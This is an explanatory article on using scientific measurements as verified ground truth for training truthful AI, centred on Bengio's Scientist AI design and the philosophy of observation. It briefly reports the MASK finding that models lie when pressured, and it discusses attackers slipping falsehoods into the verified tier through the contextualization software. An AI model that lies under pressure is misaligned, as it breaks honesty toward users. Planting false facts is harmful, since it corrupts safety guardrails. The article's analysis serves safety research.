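# Scientific measurements as ground truth for training truthful AI

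## What is ground truth, and why would a truthful AI need it?

In machine learning, ground truth is the data that a training or testing procedure treats as correct and judges everything else against. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant observations that people made on the ground to check what a satellite or aircraft had recorded. Some researchers who want AI systems to make true statements would give them a similar ground truth, a small set of records marked as verified fact that includes scientific measurements. The rest of the training data would count only as something to weigh against these records. The leading example is the Scientist AI of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for this design that presents direct measurements, completed computations and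 proofs as plain fact, and most other text as claims that somebody made.

The case for such an anchor starts from how language models learn.

### What predicting text teaches

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. At each position the model gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts the model so as to make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

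loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that came next in the text. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so it trains the model to predict a common false sentence just as it would a true one. *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the uneven frequency of facts in the training text as a primary source of false answers.

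*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early paper setting out the aim of building AI that avoids falsehoods, gives examples of errors from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and that people typically use 10% of their brains. Evans and colleagues were too pessimistic about larger models. They expected errors like these to persist however large models became, because the errors came from success at the training objective. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, first fell as models grew and then rose as they grew further. The improvement presumably came both from corrections of popular myths in the training text and from the further training developers now do after pretraining, which rewards correct answers.

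*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a growing body of work finding that models pretrained on text encode a simple notion of truth internally, as consistency with the majority of the training examples. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models obviously true and obviously false statements, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Scores swung between checkpoints rather than climbing steadily during pretraining, with a model tracking what is true at one checkpoint and what merely sounds true at the next.

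Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled for frequency by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced frequencies would put half its probability on the correct solution. When the mistakes were random, the 86-million-parameter model put 59.0% there, with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced counted against it. When the mistakes followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, essentially no preference. The model did favor correct solutions over those based on a false rule of a different construction, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. These are toy models and problems, but the result suggests that text prediction can filter out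 some random errors and mostly fails to filter out consistent falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even when every document in the corpus is correct. Their clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So adding a tier of accurate records to an ordinary corpus would not by itself make a model truthful. The training objective also has to change so that the records count as evidence about the world and not merely as more text to imitate.

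### Truthful and honest

Ground truth can be defined in two ways, which differ when a record is wrong. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as "Reality. The thing that actually happened", and gives the example of a model that predicts whether a student will graduate within six years, where the ground truth is whether the student did. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines it as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled data, and a note adds that the term does not imply that this value consistently matches the real-world one. If a clerk enters the wrong graduation year, the record is still ground truth under ISO/IEC's definition but not under Google's. ISO/IEC's definition describes training better, because the training procedure has access only to the record.

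Truthfulness also differs from honesty. Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Since nobody can build a system that is never wrong, in practice they ask for one that rarely states falsehoods and above all avoids "negligent" ones, meaning statements that an AI system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

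Ren and colleagues treat the answer a language model consistently gives to neutral questions as its belief. They then pressure the model to assert something else, for instance in a press statement, and count a lie when the assertion contradicts the belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

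Researchers disagree about whether to aim for truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness, partly because a machine's beliefs are hard to determine, and partly because training that rewards a false statement may also instil the false belief, in which case the system would pass every honesty check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent that cannot know everything, whereas honesty is always attainable. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) objects that a system can be truthful in Evans and colleagues' sense and still behave dishonestly, and it defends a notion of honesty that requires more than saying what one believes. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" differently, to describe predictions that are calibrated and not strategic, and they acknowledge that such predictions can be mistaken.

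Ground truth is needed to check whether a model is truthful, but not whether it is honest. An examiner can check honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, both of which come from the model. Checking truth requires comparing the statements with something outside the model. The MASK benchmark, for example, uses the correct answers to score accuracy but not to score honesty.

### From a thermometer to a claim about fever

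Measurements are the obvious candidate for that outside standard, but "measurement" covers at least three different things. Take a father who puts a digital thermometer under his daughter's tongue. (The figures here are invented.)

The 38.4 on the display is an *instrument reading*, which is what a device displayed or stored on one occasion. A reading can be wrong if somebody miscopied it or made it up, but if the display did show 38.4, the statement that it did is true whatever the child's actual temperature.

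But the father wants her temperature, so he has to interpret the reading. According to its calibration sheet, the thermometer reads 0.2 degrees high, so he subtracts 0.2, allows for some remaining imprecision, and gets 38.2 ± 0.2 °C. This is a *measurement result*, the value and uncertainty that someone assigns to a quantity after correcting and interpreting the readings. It depends on the calibration sheet and on the assumption that she has not just had a hot drink.

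A *scientific claim* is a general statement that measurement results support, such as "this medicine brings down fever in children". Establishing that claim takes many results and a comparison with children who did not get the medicine, because most fevers go down anyway. It also takes a definition of fever, and doctors chose the usual threshold of about 38 °C. The claim can be false even if every reading in a trial is genuine and every temperature is right.

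The "± 0.2" is the *measurement uncertainty*. It expresses how widely the values spread that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given what is known about the measurement. Part of it comes from random scatter, which shrinks with repetition. *Systematic error* does not shrink, because it shifts repeated measurements the same way. In symbols, reading number i is

rᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where T is the true temperature, b the systematic error and eᵢ a random error that varies from one reading to the next. Averaging n independent readings reduces the random part by a factor of √n and leaves b as it was. Say that a thermometer reads 0.4 degrees high and nobody knows it, that single readings scatter by about 0.2, and that the true temperature is 37.8. A hundred readings will average about 38.2, with a random error of only 0.02 or so. The result looks superb, and it puts a child without a fever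 on the wrong side of the threshold. A careful laboratory widens its stated uncertainty to allow for systematic errors that it suspects; it can hardly do so for one that has occurred to nobody. Krestnikov's wrong solutions divided along similar lines, with the random ones losing out to the truth and the consistent ones mostly holding their own, though the resemblance is an analogy and no more.

### What conditioning does to evidence

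How much a reading should change one's mind is a question for probability theory. A *prior* is the probability that a reasoner assigns to a hypothesis before taking the data into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. *Conditioning* takes the reasoner from one to the other by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the evidence E is certainly true:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

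Suppose 100 of the 1,000 children at a clinic have a fever, meaning a true temperature of 38.0 °C or more. The prior probability that a child has a fever is then 10%. The thermometer displays 38.0 or more for 90 of the children with a fever and 45 of the 900 without one. Of the 135 children with a high reading, 90 have a fever, so the posterior probability of fever given a high reading is 90/135, or about 67%.

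The same rule also yields a probability for the evidence itself. Put E in the place of H:

P(E | E) = P(E and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

When a reasoner conditions on evidence E, E gets probability 1 and keeps it, because P(E | E and F) is also 1 for any further evidence F that could occur together with E. If someone later finds that the thermometer was broken, this can and should lower the probability of fever, but it cannot lower the probability of anything the reasoner has already conditioned on.

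The exact wording of the record therefore matters a great deal. If the recorded fact is that the display showed 38.0 or more, the reading becomes certain, but the probability of fever stays at 67% and can still be revised up or down. If whoever prepares the data writes instead that the child's temperature was 38.0 or more, the fever becomes certain too, by definition, and the calculation no longer includes the 45 false alarms. If the recorded fact is that the medicine brings down fever, the result of an entire clinical trial becomes a premise, along with any errors in the trial. All three might be labelled "scientific measurement" in a training set.

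### The appeal of measurements, and a dissent

Evans and colleagues already listed sensor readings, next to maps, pictures and databases, among the things that developers could add to training text to help ground whether statements are true. The attraction is easy to see once one looks at how text fails. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth machines*, cite a case in which a model often answered "America" where the right answer was Namibia, simply because America turns up more often in the training data. A temperature does not respond to repetition in this way. A thousand people can post that the child is at 40 °C and she will be no hotter. (Copies of a report can still pass for separate measurements, so someone has to keep track of which readings are which.)

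Measurements can also be repeated by someone else with a different device, which is about the only practical way to catch a systematic error in one instrument. They can also contradict what the person measuring believes. A father convinced that his daughter has a fever may take her temperature and find that it is 36.8 °C. Munn and colleagues remark that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. They mean this as a limit on what models can learn from text, but it is also a strong argument for measurement. Galileo's telescope observations showed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's Earth-centred system cannot produce, regardless of how many books supported it.

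Munn and colleagues argue that ground truth in AI is always made by people, even when it looks like plain fact. People decide what to record, which features matter and what to discard as noise, and they attach the labels. For InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, 40 English-speaking workers picked the best answers. On this view, a model that matches its ground truth has matched the choices of whoever built the dataset, and the disagreements that went into those choices are no longer visible.

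This criticism seems right about labels, but it has less force against a thermometer. People chose which child to measure and whether to do it under the tongue or in the ear, and other people chose the temperature at which fever begins. Philosophers of science would add that the instrument itself embodies a theory of heat. But once those choices are made, nobody involved gets to pick the number on the display. The criticism is stronger for claims further removed from the reading, and human judgement enters at nearly every step between the reading and the claim about the medicine. Munn and colleagues do not think that a better match with reality would "solve" truth, though they count "thickening 'reality'" among the promising ways to improve how models evaluate it.

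Evans and colleagues use the term "ground truth process" for the people and tools that decide whether an AI's statement is unacceptably likely to be false. They assume that any such process will make mistakes, and they advise that it mark many of its judgements as provisional and keep re-evaluating them. This is hard to reconcile with conditioning on a record, which gives the record probability 1 whatever evidence turns up later.

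## How does the Scientist AI proposal treat measurements?

The Scientist AI is built around conditioning. The model would start from a broad prior, condition on an enormous dataset and output the posterior probability of any statement a user asks about. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the design in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and gave it a detailed mathematical form in 2026. The work comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

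Bengio proposes Scientist AI for safety reasons. He thinks both stages of a language model's training, first on human text and then on rewards, can give it goals that nobody chose. A model that only estimates what is true is supposed to have no such goals, so people could use it as a guardrail to check the actions that a less trustworthy AI proposes.

### From raw text to a probability

In the first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization (Bengio earlier called it truthification), software sorts the raw data into two kinds of record. The data is roughly the same material that developers use for today's models. A factual observation states something about the world outright. A *communication act* states that a named source said something, and it includes the source, venue and date. Adding "so-and-so wrote that" to the front of a doubtful sentence makes it true. *The Scientist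 AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, though the claim itself is false.

In the second step, a neural network, the Predictor, trains on these records. Given a statement y and some context x, it outputs a probability Q(y | x), and training pushes that number towards the posterior

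Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior, which favors hypotheses with short descriptions. The training loss reaches zero only when Q and Pₙ agree on every query.

Most of what people want to know is not in the records. Whether a reported claim is true is a *latent variable*, which the model never observes and has to infer. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. If the record is that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the claim itself, even in fields like psychology or history, where nearly all the data consists of things people said.

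In the last step, ordinary code uses the Predictor to estimate how much giving an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

### What happens to a flat-Earth claim

Bengio and colleagues illustrate contextualization with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². (This is how a flat Earth keeps people's feet on the ground without gravity.) The record in the dataset would state that the FAQ said so in 2025, and nothing more. The model then treats the claim as a hypothesis, T. If C is the record that the FAQ makes the claim, Bayes' rule gives

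odds of T after C = odds of T before C × P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

The Flat Earth Society would presumably publish this sentence whether or not it was true. If the probability is 0.99 either way (an invented figure), the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change. If a source would make a claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, the odds are multiplied by 90 when the source makes it. The model has to learn from the data how each source behaves, which is why communication acts carry names and dates.

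The rest of the data has to discredit the flat-Earth claim. One falling ball is not enough, because it would look the same if the ground were accelerating up to meet it. But falling objects accelerate slightly faster at the poles (9.83 m/s²) than at the equator (9.78 m/s²), whereas a flat disc accelerating upward in one piece would give the same figure everywhere. A flat-Earther can add assumptions to fit these numbers, but each one makes the theory longer, and the prior favors short descriptions.

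Repeating a claim should have little effect on whether the Scientist AI treats it as true. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat", and argue that each new declaration would only teach the model more about the people who make it. In an April 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Bengio said that an ordinary language model would start to repeat the claim if it read it often enough. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio largely granted this and turned to biases that most people share. Those biases are a stronger argument for the design, because few texts correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

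### What counts as a fact

All of this protects the model from what people say, but not from errors in the records marked as facts, the *verified tier*. The formal definition of this tier includes only directly measured values, outputs of executed computations and proven statements. Anything else is a communication act by default.

The ground-truth tier is much narrower than the phrase "scientific fact" suggests. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bengio classed even claims in scientific papers as communication acts, along with tweets. Bengio and colleagues do the same with scientific theories, so that the model can weigh competing theories against the evidence without having to accept the current consensus. "This medicine brings down fever" would therefore enter the dataset as a claim made in a journal article.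 This seems clearly right, since the model can then consider how large the trial was and who paid for it.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that programs are the most important source of hard facts, because anyone can run a program and see what comes out. Software such as Lean can check a mathematical proof line by line. It is harder to tell which measurements count as hard facts, because Bengio and colleagues do not define "directly measured". They refer in one place to verified measurements, and in another to observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements.

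A phone shows how much hangs on the phrase. Lying on a table, its accelerometer reads about 9.8 m/s², directed upward. Anyone can accept that reading, whatever shape they think the Earth is. But if whoever prepares the data writes "the table is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", the reading has turned into something very close to the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, and it has done so inside the verified tier. (Since Einstein, physicists would agree that the table accelerates upward relative to a falling object. They would not conclude that the Earth is flat.)

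Measurement results are also hard to include because every record in the dataset must be a statement that is either true or false, and "38.2 ± 0.2 °C" is not one. It could be rewritten as "her temperature was between 38.0 and 38.4", but if the ± marks a 95% interval, about 5% of such statements will be false even if every laboratory works perfectly. "The thermometer displayed 38.4" avoids this problem, as does "the laboratory reported 38.2 ± 0.2", which is a communication act.

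In the interview, Bengio suggested that scientific observations might need a different kind of syntax. He described shared scientific data as hard fact, but "a fact about an observation", which might be noisy or come from an experimenter who cheated. He seems to have had something like the instrument's reading in mind. A noisy reading still appeared on the display, but if the experimenter invented the reading, all that remains true is that they reported it, and the design already has a format for reports. In the paper that followed in July, scientific observations have no separate syntax, and each record is either a factual observation or a communication act.

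### "The Earth orbits the Sun"

Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as their example of a verified fact. This is an odd choice, because the statement is an accepted scientific theory, not an instrument reading, the output of a program or a theorem. Astronomers inferred it from many observations, including the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars, with the help of a theory of how bodies move. Under the rule for theories, it should enter the dataset as something that astronomers have said.

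Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues do allow for the example, writing that the pipeline's designers may give some scientific statements a factual meaning. This is in effect a fourth way into the tier, and it depends on the designers' judgement. One possible standard comes from the interview, where Wiblin sketched a first version in which language models, with some human oversight, would list the verified facts and include only things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan".

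Agreement is a poor test for deciding which claims to tag as verified. In Europe in 1500, it would have put the claim that the Sun moves around the Earth into the verified tier, and Galileo's later observations of Venus could not have removed it. Heliocentrism is as secure as anything in science, so tagging it does no harm in practice, but the tag is also unnecessary. A model with the astronomical readings in its dataset should reach a probability very near 1 without it. The tag changes the answer only when the evidence in the dataset falls short of certainty, and in those cases the model should be uncertain.

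### Where certainty enters the mathematics

In the formal model every statement x has a variable v(x), which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A second set of variables, X₁ to Xₙ, records which statements the data collection picked. Conditioning on the dataset means conditioning on this event:

(X₁ = x₁ and v(x₁) = 1) and … and (Xₙ = xₙ and v(xₙ) = 1)

Each bracket has two halves. The first is that the pipeline picked this statement as a record, and the second is that the statement is true. A cautious statistician might condition on the first half only and leave the second for the model to judge. Bengio and colleagues join the two with an assumption, that only true things are observed:

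if Xᵢ = x for some i, then v(x) = 1

Bengio and colleagues write that contextualization ensures this. It follows that every record has posterior probability 1, and they say that the posterior may be 0 or 1 for observations, program outputs and theorems. The Predictor's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1 because the training calculations misbehave at the extremes. They describe this limit as only a training convention, so it gives no protection. The target is still exactly 1, and further training moves the Predictor closer to it.

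Communication acts also get probability 1, so the model is as certain that the FAQ made its claim as it is that the Earth orbits the Sun. The two kinds of record differ in content. A sentence about what somebody wrote is much easier to get right than a sentence about the world, and a record of what a display showed is nearly as easy.

The assumption also matters when records conflict. The posterior exists only if the prior gives the whole dataset a probability above zero. If two laboratories' values for the same quantity both enter the dataset as facts, and the prior rules out both being true, the Predictor has no target. If they enter as reports, the dataset can contain both without contradiction, and the model can estimate which laboratory is more likely to be wrong.

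A laboratory might publish genuine readings but leave out those that don't suit it. The separate variables for selection record which statements entered the dataset, so a model could in principle learn that such a source is selective and discount it. Bengio and colleagues place deliberate attacks through the choice of data outside the scope of their analysis.

### Who assigns the tags, and what if they are wrong?

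Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in the full pipeline, engineers would decide whether to treat each database as verified, so nobody would have to judge statements one at a time. This is practical, and probably the only way to handle data on this scale. But if a database includes records from a thermometer that reads 0.4 degrees high, approving the database means treating all of those records as verified, which all have the same error.

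Wiblin said that the idea of a database of verified truths might give people with a training in the humanities "a bit of a heart attack". He asked whether a mostly accurate database would be good enough, provided that its errors were not massively and systematically biased. Bengio was "pretty sure" that a small percentage of error would not make much difference. He later added that the main reason for having verified facts is to teach the model a way of speaking. The model learns from theorems and programs what it means to state that something is true, and can then use the same syntax for questions about politics or psychology. It hardly matters for this purpose whether any particular theorem is true.

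This is a convincing account of how a model learns syntax. But the design also conditions the posterior on the facts, which gives a false fact the same weight as a true one. Whether a small percentage of errors matters depends on which records are wrong and what the model infers from them. Neither Bengio in the interview nor the paper gives a calculation. Wiblin's proviso about systematic bias also deserved more attention, because the plan is to tag whole databases at once.

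Bengio and colleagues write that contextualization may introduce rare errors, including "mis-specified observations". For safety-critical uses, they suggest more abstention and uncertainty in the answers, along with data-quality checks that flag suspicious observations. Abstention helps when the model is unsure, but a false fact makes the posterior assign certainty to something untrue, so the model may answer confidently when it should have abstained. The data-quality checks therefore have to catch the error before the model conditions on it, and the paper does not describe how they would work. It describes later training runs on a dataset enlarged with new observations, but gives no procedure for removing old records.

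An audience member at FAR.AI asked whether an attacker who knew about the tags might use them to slip falsehoods into the model. Bengio answered that only data known to be true would get the factual syntax, and that the pipeline must ensure that text attributed to a web page really comes from that page. The design offers some protection against falsehoods planted in ordinary text, since it treats them only as evidence that somebody wrote them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out attacks on the contextualization software. An attacker would have a strong reason to target that software, because the model would no longer weigh other explanations for a falsehood that had been tagged as fact.

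### What the safety theorem takes for granted

LawZero presented the July paper as a "formal safety case" in its press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar loss, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which training does not reward.

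A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount. These probabilities come from the posterior Pₙ, which depends on the verified tier. Suppose somebody swapped two samples, so a database that engineers have tagged as fact lists a toxic compound as harmless. Pₙ may then assign a low probability to harm from the compound. In that case, a Predictor that recommends the compound would not count as dangerous, and the theorem would still hold.

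Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken, that harms from honest mistakes fall outside their argument, and that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They compare an overconfident Predictor to a well-established theory that new experiments overturn. Bengio was less guarded in the FAR.AI talk, where he said that when such a system declares with high confidence that something is true or false, "you can trust it", at least as data and computing power grow without limit. That is reasonable for conclusions the model deduces from true records, but it can deduce falsehoods just as confidently if its premises include a false record.

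*Honesty and Its Limits* disputes that honesty makes an AI system safe. It argues that honesty is one desirable value among many, so an honest system need not have good values, and that the norms of honesty depend on a social role, which nobody has yet specified for AI systems. Wrong measurements are a separate weakness, because a system with good values and a well-specified role could meet every standard of honesty and still pass on the error in the toxicity database.

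### What exists so far

The 2026 paper sets requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for sorting the data and reports no experiments. In April, Bengio said that LawZero planned to release the contextualization pipeline first, along with a small guardrail model. To test the idea, LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which costs far less but gives up the mathematical guarantee. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD 300 million.

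Bengio and colleagues propose experiments for a working system that mostly concern language. One would check whether the Predictor gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased or translated, and another whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "somebody said x". It would take little work to add a test in which the experimenters plant a few false measurements in the verified tier and see how the model's answers change.

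## Can anything be measured without assuming a theory?

The Scientist AI's verified tier would admit only "directly measured" values, program outputs and proofs. Many philosophers of science would reply that, strictly, no value is directly measured, because every measurement depends on some theory of how the instrument works. They call this *theory-ladenness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates it with a thermometer. Anyone who judges a patient's temperature from the display relies on the claim that this kind of thermometer, used this way, follows body temperature closely enough. If the claim is false, the reading is no good as evidence, even if the person using the thermometer has never thought about the claim.

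### Seeing, describing and inferring

The term covers three theses, and they do not apply equally to machines.

One argument against theory-free measurement is about perception. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who thought that the Sun circles the Earth, would see the Sun climb, and Kepler would see the horizon drop away from it. Thomas Kuhn added evidence from psychology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. People who caught a brief glimpse of a black four of hearts reported an ordinary card, and noticed something wrong only after repeated showings. Scientists make this kind of mistake too. In 1875 Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical, working from the image that a flash of light left in his eyes. His photographs from 1894 showed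 irregular splashes. His old notes included some lopsided ones, which he had dismissed as accidents.

Paul Feyerabend argued that theories also give observation words their meaning. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, so "temperature" meant something different to them than to a physicist who thinks of heat as the motion of molecules, even when both wrote down the same number.

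The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made a third point in 1906, that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. In his example, a visitor to a laboratory sees an iron bar swing, carrying a mirror that throws a spot of light onto a ruler. The physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, but he needs a good deal of electrical theory to get from the spot of light to the resistance. His prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the apparatus, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one.

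Hanson's point does not apply to a digital thermometer, because it has no expectations about the number it will display. Pattern-recognition software is a less clear case, since its training determines which patterns it can recognize. Feyerabend's point applies to the label on the data but hardly at all to the digits, while Duhem's applies in full to both. *The Epistemology of Measurement*, a study based on work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes measuring as estimating a parameter in an idealized model of a physical process. The person measuring uses theoretical and statistical assumptions to infer a range of values from the instrument's final state. On this account, theory enters between the instrument reading and the measurement result.

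### The dispute over protocol sentences

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, argued over much the same question that the verified tier raises. They wanted to test science against "protocol sentences", the plainest possible records of what someone observed, but they disagreed about whether any such sentence could be beyond doubt.

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, thought some statements were certain. In a 1934 paper on the foundation of knowledge, he gave examples like "here now blue", which a person uses to register an experience while having it. Schlick argued that nobody can understand such a statement and be wrong about it, because understanding it involves attending to the experience. The certainty ends with the experience, though. Once someone writes the words down, "here" and "now" no longer refer to anything, and the note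 becomes a hypothesis about what somebody once saw. Such statements could therefore bring a test to a satisfying end, but nobody could store them in a dataset or build on them afterwards.

Otto Neurath denied that any sentence is safe from revision. He compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, never in dry dock. His deliberately clumsy model protocol sentence of 1932 records that Otto noted at 3:17 that he had thought at 3:16 that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, perceived by Otto. The layers let a later reader locate an error in different parts of the sentence. If there was no table, the reader can drop the innermost part and keep the rest as the record of a hallucination. If Otto lied, it is still true that he made the note, and if somebody forged the note, the reader can reject that claim too. The Scientist AI's communication acts have a similar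 form, but Neurath would not have given the outer layer probability 1, as Bengio and colleagues do.

Schlick objected that if any sentence can be rejected, a consistent fairy tale is as good as physics. Carl Hempel, who sided with Neurath, answered in 1935 that the system we call true is the one that the scientists of our culture actually adopt. This answer is weak because it does not explain why they should adopt one system over another. Hempel later held that observation sentences report facts that several people can check, such as a pointer standing at a numbered mark on a dial. Because several people can check them, such instrument readings are far more useful than "here now blue", though less certain.

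Karl Popper, who was close to the Circle but not a member, also treated such reports as hypotheses. In 1934 he wrote that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because "glass" and "water" imply how the things would behave in further tests. Popper's *basic statements* are reports of an observable event at a particular place and time. Scientists decide whether to accept them, much as a jury reaches a verdict, and can reopen any of them. He compared science to a building in a swamp, whose builders stop driving the piles when they are firm enough to carry the structure, even though they never reach rock.

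In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that knowledge has a self-certifying foundation, which he called the Myth of the Given. He argued that an experience without conceptual content cannot justify a belief, and that one with conceptual content depends on other things the person knows. His example is John, a young tie seller who calls a blue tie green under his shop's new electric lights. After a few corrections, John learns to make the more cautious claim that the tie "looks green", but even this requires him to know what it is for something to be green and in what light one can tell. Sellars also required that a person who reports an observation know that such reports are reliable. Many later philosophers find this too strict and ask only that the reports be reliable. On either view, a report supports a belief only to the extent that such reports are reliable, and people can be wrong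 about how reliable they are.

Few philosophers still look for a pure observation language. *The Terminal Obsession* (2025) argues that the problem comes from a strict form of empiricism, which gives the experiential content of science a different status from the rest, though its proponents have never managed to say how to separate the two. The verified tier also requires a way to separate them.

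### How thermometry escaped its circle

Neurath's ship is only a metaphor, and it does not show that rebuilding at sea gets anyone to a better ship. The history of the thermometer does, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, puts the difficulty in general terms. Someone wants to know a quantity X, here temperature, but can observe only Y, the height of a liquid in a tube. This takes a law that connects them:

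X = f(Y)

Testing the law that relates X to Y requires comparing their values, but the only way to get a value of X is to use that law.

Thermometer makers marked 0 at the melting point of ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, and divided the space between into equal steps. They first had to establish, without a thermometer, that these points are fixed. Equal steps correspond to equal changes in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

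In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water. He expected the mixture to be halfway between the two, at 40 on the 80-degree scale he used. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But the mixture comes out halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and nobody could check this without a thermometer they already trusted. Using different theories of caloric, John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be warmer than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that they must be cooler.

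Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s by assuming less. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with one another, whatever temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the kind of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C. But air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. The test requires almost no theory of heat, only the principle that an object has one temperature at a time.

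Agreement between instruments does not prove that they are accurate. If air expands unevenly, all air thermometers will share the error. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Chang observes, in a passage quoted in the NYU notes, that his critics' methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

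Chang calls the solution *epistemic iteration*. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the old standard with the new. Touch was good enough to show that liquid in a tube rises as things get warmer. People then found that the tube was steadier than touch and used it to identify touch's mistakes, such as judging lukewarm water to be hot when the hand is cold. Later in the nineteenth century, William Thomson (who became Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through thermodynamics, without reference to any particular substance. Physicists used gas thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the theory's ideal gas, and then corrected the thermometers by that amount.

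An example in the NYU notes, based on a problem of Daniel Fahrenheit's, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Fahrenheit wanted the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the result. Suppose that the liquids alone would settle at 60 degrees and that the vessel supplies a tenth of the total heat capacity (the figures are invented):

result = 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × temperature of the vessel

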